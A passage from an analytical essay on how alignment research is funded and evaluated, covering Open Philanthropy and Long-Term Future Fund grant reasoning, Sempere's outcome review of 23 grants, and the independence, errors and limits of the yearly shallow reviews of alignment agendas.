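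Open Philanthropy also wrote down what could change its mind. It expected to renew the grant after a year and to carry out a deeper reassessment after two. At that point, it would probably want to see at least one of the following:

- a stronger case for the relevance of agent foundations that was also easier to evaluate;
- impressive results from MIRI's newer agenda, which was closer to mainstream machine learning;
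- some other new positive impact.

This is close to a condition, with a deadline, for dropping an agenda, and few alignment funders have published anything so specific. But the last item is broad enough that Open Philanthropy could have met its own test without any progress in the research.

### How a sceptical funder came to give $7.7 million

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI early, with $3.75 million over three years to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) cites a very positive review of logical induction as a main reason for the grant. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher whom the field generally regarded as outstanding.

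None of the outside reviewers assessed logical induction in 2016, because MIRI hadn't written it up yet and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano had reviewed it, after hearing a presentation. The panel judged MIRI's productivity largely without the result that would do most for its reputation. Outside reviews are limited by the work reviewers see, and theorists' best results are often still unfinished when a review takes place.

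But Open Philanthropy didn't claim in its 2017 write-up that the agenda was succeeding. On balance, its advisors' opinions still left it sceptical of the research, though it had become more confident that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can reasonably pay for a small chance of a huge benefit while expecting the project to fail. Open Philanthropy's other main reason for the grant was unrelated to MIRI's results. It had made more grants in AI safety since 2016, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

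| Award | Amount | Main reasons for the decision or its size |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Doubts about the research, outweighed by uncertainty about those doubts and MIRI's other contributions |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | One very positive outside review, and less concern about appearing to endorse MIRI |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | Much the same pros and cons as before, with the amount set by committee votes |
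| February 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | Much the same pros and cons as before, with the amount set by committee votes |

The 2019 figure includes a later addition to the $2,112,500 grant that MIRI (2019) first announced. Open Philanthropy's write-up, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), appeared at about the time the deeper reassessment was due, but it reports no new technical review and refers readers to earlier write-ups for the arguments. By then MIRI was keeping most new results private, so a review of its papers by outside experts would have covered much less of its work.

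According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, staff and trusted outside advisors on the committee each voted on how to divide a fixed budget among several organisations, and Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to set the amounts. If three members wanted to give MIRI $1 million, $2 million and $6 million, for example, MIRI would get $3 million, which none of them had proposed. The size of a grant therefore doesn't show what any member thought of the research.

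Open Philanthropy admitted that it wasn't giving these organisations as much oversight and vetting as it wanted, and that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations had been deeper than they were. A donor who gave to MIRI assuming Open Philanthropy's experts had checked its progress was making this mistake. Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022 and handed its role to two grantmaking teams.

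In April 2020 MIRI (2020) announced the last of these awards as its largest grant to date. Combined with the second half of the 2019 grant, it came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. The main funders behind Open Philanthropy provided about $6.24 million, and the other $1.46 million was to come through a partnership with Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. MIRI (2020) later added a note that Open Philanthropy had decided not to proceed with the partnership. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) repeats that the pros and cons of the grant were similar to those in past write-ups.

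By the end of that year, MIRI's leaders had concluded that their private research programme had largely failed, so the record grant made months earlier was not a reliable sign that the programme was going well. The grant was for general support, so it could also pay for Scott Garrabrant's public work on agent foundations. But no published finding accompanied the increase in funding to show that MIRI had made more progress than Open Philanthropy expected.

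### What the Long-Term Future Fund expected of theorists

The Long-Term Future Fund makes much smaller grants, and some of its older write-ups are unusually candid. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) covers 21 grants totaling $875,150. In it, Oliver Habryka tried to give his real reasons for each grant he recommended and his biggest hesitations.

A funder may expect less than the applicant is aiming for. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) reports a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi, a computer scientist who planned, among other things, to formalise what it means for a system to be directed at a goal. Adam Gleave, one of the fund's managers, doubted that Shimi or anyone else would find a definition that everybody accepted, but he expected attempts to find one to expose hidden assumptions and lead to more precise categories. The grant could therefore meet Gleave's expectations without solving the problem Shimi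 set out to work on.

Another manager, Evan Hubinger, supported a grant of $3,273 for an experimental version of a cautious agent designed by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter. He suspected that the theory's guarantees would fundamentally break down when applied to deep learning. He backed the project anyway, partly because of Cohen's record and partly because the work would educate the person doing it. An experiment showing that the guarantees fail would have matched his expectation, though a reader who saw only the grant might think he had confidence in the theory.

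Hubinger thought that researchers who had already done good work should have "a sort of tenure", so that they could pursue ideas other people didn't find exciting. He applied this view to John Wentworth, who received $35,000 in 2021 to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis. Four of the fund's six managers gave the application the highest possible score. Hubinger was excited by the project but would have funded Wentworth even without it. He also didn't expect the analysis to change his mind much about whether AI systems might turn out aligned by default.

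That December, the fund recommended another $50,000 for Wentworth, this time for six months of general research. In the report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*, Hubinger writes that Wentworth's work has consistently impressed him and that the new grant is more open-ended than the earlier ones. He doesn't mention how the test of the hypothesis had gone, although Wentworth had published an update on it that year. The fund had good reasons to support Wentworth again, but readers can't use its explanation to judge the first project.

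The fund did plan to evaluate three other theory grants. In April 2019 it gave $30,000 each to independent researchers who wanted to clarify concepts in AI safety. One hoped to prove what particular AI systems can and can't represent, so that developers wouldn't have to rely on intuition about which systems are safe. The fund manager who recommended all three grants wrote that researchers at MIRI would assess the quality of the work. The write-up gives no date or standard for these assessments and no indication of whether they would be public.

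### Alex Turner's three grants

Alex Turner's grants are easier to follow because Habryka quoted his earlier write-ups each time the fund renewed its support. Turner was a doctoral student working on impact measures, which penalise an AI's side effects. He received three grants of $30,000, in April 2019, September 2020 and May 2021.

In his first application, Turner asked what equation captures an agent's impact on its environment, and how to use that equation so that an AI built to make paperclips would make only a few thousand. He believed his impact measure went "a long way" towards answering both questions. With the grant, he aimed to produce publishable material for his thesis and think deeply about corrigibility and mild optimisation.

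Habryka thought work on impact measures was very unlikely to bring much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment, and several other researchers agreed with him. He admired the way Turner had taught himself the mathematics, asked for criticism early and explained his ideas clearly. But he wouldn't have recommended the grant, or at least not such a large one, if other people he trusted hadn't been excited about the research.

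By September 2020 Habryka was still sceptical of impact measures, but Turner's results had made him "substantially more open" to learning something from them. He also praised *Reframing Impact*, the series in which Turner tried to explain what he had earlier failed to get across. The second grant was for work on a different question, when and why AI designs seek power over their environment.

The third grant was for formalising the problem of avoiding side effects, work Turner hoped to continue and possibly finish. Habryka wrote that he hadn't looked into this application in much more detail, because he had evaluated the previous two thoroughly and his views hadn't changed much since September. The third grant involved the least new checking, though it might look like the strongest endorsement because Turner had the longest record by then. The second write-up is better evidence of progress,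 because in it a doubter reports that the results shifted his view.

Turner produced publishable work and finished his doctorate in 2022, so he met the most concrete of his original aims. His belief that the method would do much to limit an advanced AI's impact remains unproven, and a grader could not check whether he met his aim to "think deeply". None of the three write-ups goes through the original aims one by one.

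### Surveying the alumni of AI Safety Camp

The fund made a more direct attempt to find out what its money had achieved at AI Safety Camp, a programme where newcomers work in teams on research projects. In April 2019 it gave the camp $25,000, although Habryka wasn't sure whether past camps had led to significant positive outcomes. By the time of the next grant, he was more worried. Participants in the second camp had all produced something, such as a paper or a code repository, but he saw no sign that alignment researchers had commented on any of it. He suspected the newcomers weren't getting enough mentoring.

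Before the fund gave the camp another $85,000 in 2021, Habryka surveyed some past participants and talked to alumni who had since done promising work. Some reported very substantial benefits, and none had noticed substantial harm. The least enthusiastic thought the camp had been only slightly less valuable than what they would have done otherwise. Habryka still saw little improvement in the mentoring.

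This is better than relying on a general impression, because the fund named a worry and later looked for evidence. But talking to alumni who had done well favours the camp, and people may be generous about a programme that helped them enter the field. The survey was also mostly about what participants gained, and it doesn't show whether the camp's research projects answered their original questions.

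### Sempere's evaluation of 23 grants

The most systematic public comparison, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), came from outside the fund. It covers grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, whose recipients had had at least two years to produce something. Nuño Sempere searched briefly for each recipient on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He mostly worked without asking other people, because involving them would have taken far more effort and he wanted to see how much he could learn on his own.

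He judged each grant on its own terms, by whether it had achieved the purpose in the fund's write-up or something similarly valuable. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest. The other 23 came out as follows:

| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
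| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

Sempere was intuitively disappointed by a success rate of "30 to 40%", though he added that it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. His table supports several rates. Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. If all six grants with very little information had also gone well, those figures would rise to 74% and 76%.

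The missing information matters more than the number of grants suggests, because those six grants averaged about $48,000, compared with about $30,000 for the rest. Those six and the five he left out account for nearly half of the money in the rounds he examined.

Of the grants Sempere could judge, equal numbers did better and worse than expected. This is mild evidence that the fund wasn't overoptimistic, because an overoptimistic funder should see more grants do worse than expected than better. But the fund hadn't given probabilities, so Sempere had to infer what it had expected, and a different reader could have sorted the grants differently.

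The table also can't show how theoretical research performed, because it combines research grants with videos, forecasting tools and community projects, and Sempere published individual verdicts for only two of the grants. One was $39,000 to Robert Miles for videos about alignment, which Sempere rated more successful than expected because average views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. He cautioned that it was still unclear whether the videos had produced researchers or donors. The other was $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow, which he rated as successful as expected, based partly on the organiser's own account.

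Turner's first grant was in the April 2019 round, so Sempere may have assessed it in his full document, which goes through the recipients one by one. He shared the document with some of the fund's managers but did not publish it, because public verdicts could distress people or damage their reputations and his judgements were speculative. He thought most recipients had taken sensible risks even if their projects failed.

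In a separate question to readers, *What should the norms around privacy and evaluation in the EA community*, Sempere (2021) listed five options, from publishing every evaluation to publishing only a summary. He chose to publish the summary and two examples, one about a public figure and one with the recipient's permission, because this seemed least risky. A commenter argued in reply that when a quick search finds little, an evaluator should conclude only that "it's unclear what happened".

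At first, Sempere took a lack of information as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of the grants, he found results that were unpublished, hard to locate or hard for an outsider to interpret. A shallow review that relies on public outputs will make the same error about some theorists.

### Whether renewed funding is evidence of success

Another grant is weaker evidence that the last one worked if the funder also renews many unsuccessful projects, though people often treat it as proof. Suppose a funder renews 90% of successful projects and 60% of unsuccessful ones, because it mainly backs people with good records. If a reader thought a project was 50% likely to have succeeded, learning that it was renewed should raise that estimate only to 60%.

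A renewal could even lower the estimated chance that the research succeeded. Suppose half of the successful researchers never apply again because a university or company has hired them, while all the unsuccessful ones reapply. With the same funder, a renewal would then lower the estimate from 50% to about 43%. These numbers are invented, but the situation is plausible. Shimi wanted a long-term job at an organisation, and Gleave thought it reasonable to support him while he looked for one. A good outcome could have ended his need for grants. The fund gave him another $17,355 later in 2021 because it still liked his research and he was short of money.

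The funder's budget also affects the decision. The Long-Term Future Fund spent $1.4 million in 2020 and expected to be able to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021. A project that narrowly missed funding in 2020 might have been funded in 2021 without being any better. The fund's report *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists $675,000 received from the investor Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so another donor's decision helped determine how much the fund could give.

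A small grant doesn't always mean that the funder had low expectations. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave MIRI $50,000, even though Habryka considered it one of the most competent teams trying to improve the long-term future. He thought it was making real progress, such as logical induction, although he wasn't confident of the rate. He kept the grant small because MIRI already had solid funding, and would have thought about it very differently if he had tens of millions of dollars a year to give away. Open Philanthropy had awarded MIRI over $2 million that February while remaining unsure of the value of its research.

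Even the donor's name can be misleading. Wentworth's $50,000 came from a private funder because the Long-Term Future Fund worried that open-ended research might include work it couldn't legally support as a charity. Someone who looked only at the fund's spending would have thought it had stopped supporting him. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund and also worked at Open Philanthropy, warned readers of the December 2021 report not to use the fund's decisions to predict Open Philanthropy's.

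A renewal is stronger evidence when the funder names a result that changed its mind, as Open Philanthropy did for logical induction in 2017 and Habryka did for Turner's research in 2020. A grader can learn much more from these explanations than from the amount of money. A refusal to renew would be just as useful if the funder explained that the research had failed, rather than only that the funder's priorities had changed, but funders rarely publish their reasons for ending support.

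### Why funders keep evaluations private

Detailed reports take time that funders could spend choosing grants. Habryka, in *Long-Term Future Fund*, blamed a heavy workload for the short explanations in the November 2019 round. By December 2021 the fund had more grants to describe, and Bergal expected most future write-ups to be a single sentence. This made the fund harder to evaluate while it was giving away more money.

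In 2021 the fund stopped requiring recipients to accept a public report, partly to protect their privacy. *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* explains that several people had avoided applying because of the reports. Some might worry about future employers, or not want others to know that they had asked for help with their mental health. The fund decided that reaching more applicants was worth the loss of transparency. Only two recipients in the December 2021 round asked for their grants to be left out, so little transparency was lost at first.

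Donors objected in the comments. One proposed that the fund publish the amount it spent on each type of private grant without naming anyone, and the fund's representative liked the idea. Another worried that donations could disappear into "mysterious black holes". A later head of EA Funds replied that the organisation passed private grants to private funders, and that the funds were mostly for donors who were happy to rely on the managers' judgement. A critic answered that Giving What We Can, which encourages charitable donations, was recommending such funds to "most people", who couldn't be expected to know whether the managers' judgement was good.

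Publishing can also invite unfair criticism. *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants* (2024) discusses how short many of these write-ups are. One commenter called it a travesty that so many valuable analyses stay private, but predicted that if Open Philanthropy released them, somebody would dig into a single one and make a controversy of its flaws. He thought outsiders' unreasonable expectations made it very hard for any one organisation to become more open.

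Funders' old explanations for their grants can also become harder to find. *Longterm Wiki*, an automatically compiled index, lists Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to MIRI but reports that the original web address led only to a general page about Coefficient Giving's funds. When a funder moves or removes its explanations, they become harder to compare with what happened, even if the funder has nothing to hide.

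The concern about individuals is the most persuasive reason, particularly for early-career theorists. A person who takes a long shot with $30,000 shouldn't have to read a stranger's verdict on it for the rest of their working life. Research would also suffer if people responded by proposing only safe projects. These concerns justify withholding names but not overall results. Sempere published totals without identifying the people whose projects failed, using brief searches that cost the fund nothing.

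Totals for theory grants alone are harder to anonymise. If a fund makes four theory grants in a round and reports that three failed, readers will try to guess which three. The fund could wait several years and combine the results of many rounds, or publish individual verdicts only with the recipients' consent. Relying on consent would overrepresent successes, since recipients are more likely to agree to publish a good verdict, so the fund should also report how many declined.

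Some funders already collect estimates that would make a later comparison easier. According to a summary of Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement* (2021), six recommenders estimated how valuable each additional dollar would be to each applicant, then discussed and adjusted their estimates. These aren't probabilities of specific outcomes, so nobody could calculate a Brier score from them. But the fund could ask the same people to rate the projects again three years later, without showing them their old answers, and publish how closely the two sets agree.

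## How independent and how accurate the records are

If the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked the same people to rate the same projects twice, it would learn whether they had changed their minds, but not whether someone with no ties to the projects would agree with them. The shallow reviews and LessWrong's Annual Review have a similar weakness, because a small community wrote them largely about itself.

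### Who writes, who informs and who pays

A record can depend on the researchers it covers in three ways. They or their colleagues may write it, they may supply the information in it, and their funders may also pay for it.

| Record | Who writes it | Whose information they use | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 shallow review | Gavin Leech, who had worked with some of the groups | Public documents and private correspondence | Nobody, though Lightspeed Grants had funded his firm |
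| 2024 shallow review | A small team | Public documents, plus comments from researchers | Manifund donors and Open Philanthropy |
| 2025 shallow review | A larger team, including a researcher from the 2023 entries | Public documents, plus answers from people involved in quiet agendas | Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy |
| Annual Review | LessWrong's users, including the posts' authors | The posts and whatever the users know | LessWrong runs it, mostly with volunteer reviewers |
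| Grant write-ups | The funder's staff | Applications, references and sometimes unpublished results | The funder itself |

In *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, Leech disclosed that he often worked with the Alignment of Complex Systems group, had worked with the shard theory team, and had received an open-ended grant for his firm from Lightspeed. He also thanked 26 people for comments, 12 of whom are named in the edition's entries or appendices.

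One of the 12 was Tomáš Gavenčiak, whom Leech had listed under two projects at the Alignment of Complex Systems group. Two years later, he co-wrote the 2025 edition by Arb Research. The entries are unsigned, so readers can't tell whether anyone reviewed their own colleagues.

These ties don't seem to have kept bad news out of the reviews. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists one of the Alignment of Complex Systems group's projects as inactive. In the acknowledgements, the team thanked Vanessa Kosoy and Gabriel Alfour, who lead agendas on the list, but also Dmitry Vaintrob and Leon Lang, whose criticisms of other agendas appear in the review.

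An author with no connections would probably make more mistakes. Most of the corrections came from the researchers, and several of them made the researchers' own work look less impressive. Alex Altair asked the team to remove a problem that his agenda wasn't meant to solve, and a former member of the sharp left turn group asked Leech to remove credit for a paper. But these researchers chose to write in. A researcher whose entry is too flattering has little reason to report it, so the remaining mistakes probably favour the researchers.

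Funding is a separate concern, because Open Philanthropy topped up the funding for the 2024 edition and also funds some of the work reviewed. The reviewers listed Open Philanthropy as a funder in 15 entries, and one commenter pointed out that it also funded a group whose entry hadn't mentioned this. The conflict is weaker for theoretical work. Only one of the 14 entries in the theory section, shard theory, lists Open Philanthropy, and that money came through MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The reviewers also don't rate agendas, so a funder could influence little beyond which agendas they include and which critics they cite.

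Funders' own write-ups are the least independent, because a funder that calls a grant a success is also praising its own judgement. Nuño Sempere's evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund was more independent than anything the fund wrote about itself, although he had possible conflicts of interest with some recipients.

### Why three records aren't three confirmations

An agenda may have a live entry in a shallow review, a highly ranked post in the Annual Review and a renewed grant. The three groups of people behind these records may all be reacting to the same few posts, so their agreement may not be independent.

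The records of John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions come from overlapping groups of people. He publishes most of this work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The 2024 reviewers chose which forum posts to look at partly by readers' votes, so forum users influenced which research the reviewers noticed. Some of those users also vote in the Annual Review, where Wentworth's posts have done well. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who recommended grants to Wentworth, reads the same forums.

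Some people have a role in more than one record. Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, which organises the Annual Review and published all three shallow reviews. He also wrote many of the Long-Term Future Fund's most detailed grant explanations. Kosoy leads a research agenda, commented on the 2024 shallow review and is one of the Annual Review's most active reviewers. LessWrong's staff promoted Leech's 2023 shallow review on the site and its users later voted it into the top 50, so even its good reception came from the community it describes.

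Favourable mentions are weaker evidence when they rely on the same source. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an agenda is making real progress, and that a favourable mention is three times as likely if it is as if it isn't. Three independent mentions would each triple the odds, taking them from 1:1 to 27:1, or about 96%. If all three mentions relied on the same popular post, the odds should rise only to 3:1, or 75%.

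The records are partly independent. A fund manager may have seen unpublished results, and a LessWrong reviewer may have tried to use the idea, so it helps to look for what each person checked that the others hadn't. The seven professors who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy in 2016 saw only part of the research, but they added more independent evidence than several more LessWrong votes would have. An outsider who works through a proof adds even more, at least about whether the proof is correct.

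### Errors, omissions and corrections

Leech warned that the 2023 edition probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims, and that nobody, including him, had read all the material in it. Readers reported more than ten mistakes and omissions in the comments alone.

Some of these errors would have misled anyone who tracked an agenda over time. The entry for the Learning-Theoretic Agenda listed three to six full-time employees, but a member wrote that it had about two and "another major contributor". Leech changed the estimate to 2. The next year's team put it at 3 and added Diffractor's name. If Diffractor was the other contributor, the agenda hadn't grown, and without the correction it might have seemed to shrink.

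Leech marked a few of his changes as edits, but not this one, so a reader of the 2023 edition today sees a mixture of what he believed in November 2023 and what people told him later.

A correction can also take a year to have an effect. Leech had used "prosaic alignment" for the routine tuning of models. A commenter objected that Paul Christiano had coined the term for the problem of aligning AI built with known methods, not for prosaic techniques. The 2024 team switched to "iterative alignment" and acknowledged Christiano's meaning in a footnote. They said reviewers should generally choose names that the people being reviewed would endorse.

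Other mistakes carried over from one edition to the next. In 2023 Leech cited Nate Soares as a critic of the Open Agency Architecture. A reader pointed out that Soares had been summarising the plan and had written that he was "simply attempting to regurgitate the idea". The team reused the link for guaranteed safe AI in the 2024 edition, and the same reader repeated the comment there.

Later reviews can also omit correct information. Leech listed a paper by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt as a critique of behavior alignment theory. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists "none found" under critiques in the corresponding entry. Someone who read only the later edition would think nobody had challenged the agenda.

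The 2024 team left out Steve Byrnes even though they started from the previous year's list, which included his agenda, and Leech had thanked him for comments on that edition. Byrnes also had public work from 2024, including a long series of posts. He mentioned the omission but said it was fine because the team couldn't cover everything. A less established researcher might not have commented.

An hour of reading was enough for the team to find Altair's agenda, but not to describe it accurately. His corrections affected almost every part of the entry. He changed the staff estimate and the labels, and gave the team a missing colleague's name and two more posts. He also told them that he now called the project "Dovetail research", which they couldn't have found by searching because he hadn't yet published the name anywhere.

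The 2025 edition introduced a new type of error. A commenter from AE Studio, a consultancy that also does alignment research, reported that the three outputs listed for its agenda had correct links but made-up titles. The entry also cited a critique that apparently didn't exist, with a placeholder for its web address. The commenter suspected that a language model had invented the titles and the critique. When another reader asked how much AI had helped, Arb Research replied that the team had written the review entirely themselves and pointed to notes on how they had used language models. The reply doesn't explain the invented titles, and anyone who had clicked the critique's link would have noticed the problem.

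Nobody has published an error rate for any edition, but it wouldn't be hard to estimate one by checking the title, authors and date of randomly chosen outputs. The sample would need to be fairly large, because finding no errors in 30 outputs would still be compatible with an error rate of almost 10%. Staff estimates and theories of change are harder to verify from public documents, so whoever does the check should also ask the researchers about those.

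### Staff and money can't be compared between editions

In 2023, Leech usually gave a single number for an agenda's staff, often with a question mark. The 2024 team mostly gave wide ranges, such as 1–10 or 10–50, which was more honest about what they knew but makes changes nearly impossible to detect. For instance, they estimated that weak-to-strong generalization had 10–50 full-time equivalents, and Arb Research's 2025 estimate is 2–20, so the staff could have doubled from 10 to 20 or fallen from 50 to 2.

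The estimates for iterative alignment, the largest agenda, have the same problem. They went from about 1,000 to "1000+" and then to more than 500 "in some sense", but all three would be right if the number had stayed at 1,100 throughout.

The funding field is worse because its meaning changed. In 2023, "resources" could mean an organisation's whole income, a grant or a guess, while the 2024 figures cover only public announcements. This is why the figures for QACI couldn't show a decline.

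| Agenda or organisation | "Resources" in the 2023 edition | Publicly announced funding in the 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning | $12,222,246 (the Center for Human-Compatible AI's total for 2021) | More than $1,500 |
| Open Agency Architecture, later part of guaranteed safe AI | Very roughly £50 million | More than $10 million |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | £3,375,081 (one year's income) | $1,327,000 |
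| FAR, which studies the robustness of AI systems | $1,507,686 (income for 2022) | $10,260,827 |

Reward learning's funding appears to drop by more than 99.9% in a year because the first figure covers an entire research centre, while the second covers only the grants the reviewers could find. The apparent growth at FAR is more plausible, but part of it comes from comparing one year's income with announcements over two years. Adding up figures within one edition can also give a wrong total. Leech listed Redwood Research's whole budget of $5.3 million under two separate entries, so adding up the column would count it twice.

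### Old work that looks new and work that never appears

A new entry may not be a new agenda, because the reviewers searched more widely each year. In 2023 a commenter complained of a "LessWrong bias" and pointed Leech to 16 projects that the US National Science Foundation had already funded, with grants of $250,000 to $800,000 each. After a quick look, Leech replied that only one of the researchers, Sharon Li, seemed to be doing work relevant to AGI (AI about as generally capable as people). The commenter thought most of the projects were potentially relevant and pointed out that Open Philanthropy's staff had helped evaluate them.

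The 2024 team gave the programme its own entry, with Li as one of two named researchers and $18 million in grants. A reader comparing the two editions would think a large effort in academic safety engineering was new, but at least some of it was a year old. The commenter was right that the programme belonged on the list, although that doesn't show whether its projects will help with advanced AI.

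Other work is never listed. The 2023 edition drew partly on private correspondence, but the later teams used only public information and warned that this would make them wrong by an unknown amount. Arb Research tried to include early-stage work that is hard to explain, but admitted that "in general we fail". The team mostly found problems that people can already write papers about, and didn't look at privately shared documents or Discord discussions.

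This bias matters most for agent foundations, where people can spend years looking for the right question. Reviewers may miss a theorist who shares half-formed ideas with five colleagues, but they can find an experimental team's paper even if its result is modest. If theory's share of the outputs fell between editions, theorists may have done less, or the search may have improved most for papers.

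### Whether a long list exaggerates progress

The commenter who thought the reviews' length would fool people had a reasonable worry, because a long list can seem complete even to people who know of a gap in it. One reader of the 2024 edition called it "game-changing" to have the whole field in one place and had the impression that the team had left out almost nothing, but then asked them to add the reader's own project. The team had warned that the list wasn't exhaustive, and Byrnes's entry was missing when they published it.

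But a long review can also make progress hard to find. A commenter on the 2023 edition asked whether alignment researchers had produced even one genuinely new proof in more than ten years, or only "lenses" and subjective views. Part of the answer was already in the post. Under Google DeepMind's general alignment work, Leech had listed a paper on doubly-efficient debate and mentioned that it came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. A reader would have had to find that remark among dozens of entries and know what it meant.

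The team says they built an index for looking things up. This is a good answer to the complaint about length, because a shorter index would be less useful, but a weaker one for people who want to know which agendas are working. The 2024 reviewers offered no judgements of quality beyond a link to one researcher's opinion of the year's best work.

The critiques field could have filled some of this gap, but it contains little on theory, where outsiders most need help. The reviewers found no critique for eight of the 14 theory entries for 2024. A ninth, for Vincent Conitzer's group FOCAL, has only criticism that the group submitted about itself. An agenda with no listed critique may still have serious problems, as the lost critique of behavior alignment theory shows.

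### Deep reviews cost about 100 hours each

A commenter on the 2023 edition had written about three opinionated assessments of other people's alignment agendas. Each took around 100 hours "just to clearly state why I disagreed with it", without trying to resolve the disagreement. This is one person's estimate, but Daniel Dewey, working for Open Philanthropy, also spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda, and David Matolcsi studied infra-Bayesianism for months.

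At about 100 hours each, deep reviews of the roughly 70 agendas in the 2025 edition would take 7,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. The edition's reviews took about two hours each, or 140 hours in total, not counting the search. That difference explains why nobody has graded the whole field, but it doesn't excuse a funder from reviewing an agenda deeply before spending millions on it. A funder could pay one person to do ten such reviews in about half a year.

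Another commenter proposed a survey that would look at the whole field from a single point of view and describe the assumptions each agenda depends on. The commenter thought that alignment researchers had plenty of perspectives but too little convergence, and that people often couldn't tell whether they were talking about the same thing. The confused argument over *Realism about Rationality* supports this. Such a survey would be much more useful for grading than an index, but the commenter admitted that it would be unfair to some agendas, because its authors would understand and cover some better than others.

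Spending more time on a review doesn't make the reviewer more independent. People rarely spend 100 hours on an agenda unless they already think it is promising or wrong. Two deep reviews by people who start with opposite expectations would be more convincing than one, particularly if both reviewers agreed on which steps remained unproven.

### A wiki, a repository or somebody's opinion

Several readers wanted researchers to maintain the list themselves. One suggested turning the 2023 edition into a community wiki, where people could post descriptions of their work that they endorsed. Another imagined a directory of documents, each owned by a researcher, with a maintainer who would occasionally remind owners to update them. This would have prevented many of the errors in staff, names and outputs.

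The index would make the record less independent, though, because researchers would write their own entries, and those who had lost interest in an agenda would have little reason to record its failure. The first commenter also noted that somebody would have to decide which projects were legitimate, and suggested letting readers vote. Voting would bring the Annual Review's bias towards popular work into the index too. Another commenter expected the 2023 edition to be "a rare moment of clarity", partly because people would start trying to influence the list once it mattered.

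The website AI Plans, whose organisers replied to the wiki proposal, takes a more critical approach. It collects agendas and asks people to comment on their strengths and weaknesses. Its judges for one criticism event included Soares and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, both of whom had strong views on alignment research. Leech had listed the site among earlier surveys, with the remark "mostly irrelevant".

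In a comment on the 2024 edition, a reader proposed a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code and tracking every change to it. Researchers could propose corrections to their entries, and anyone could see what had changed and when. This is the best of the easy remedies for checking old promises, because if a researcher replaced an ambitious aim with an easier one, the old version would remain in the history. The reader also suggested charts of the field's growth, but put "progress" in quotation marks because more people working on something doesn't guarantee better results.

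Arb Research adopted part of this proposal in 2025 by publishing its data and processing code on GitHub. The team didn't hand the entries over to researchers or add deep reviews, and it still asked readers to report mistakes in the comments for the team to fix. Leech's opinions on the year had grown too long for the post, so they went into a separate essay.

Because the data are public, others can add what the team left out. A critic could add two columns for the ten agendas they know best, one quoting each agenda's original aim with its date and another explaining how much of that aim the researchers had achieved.
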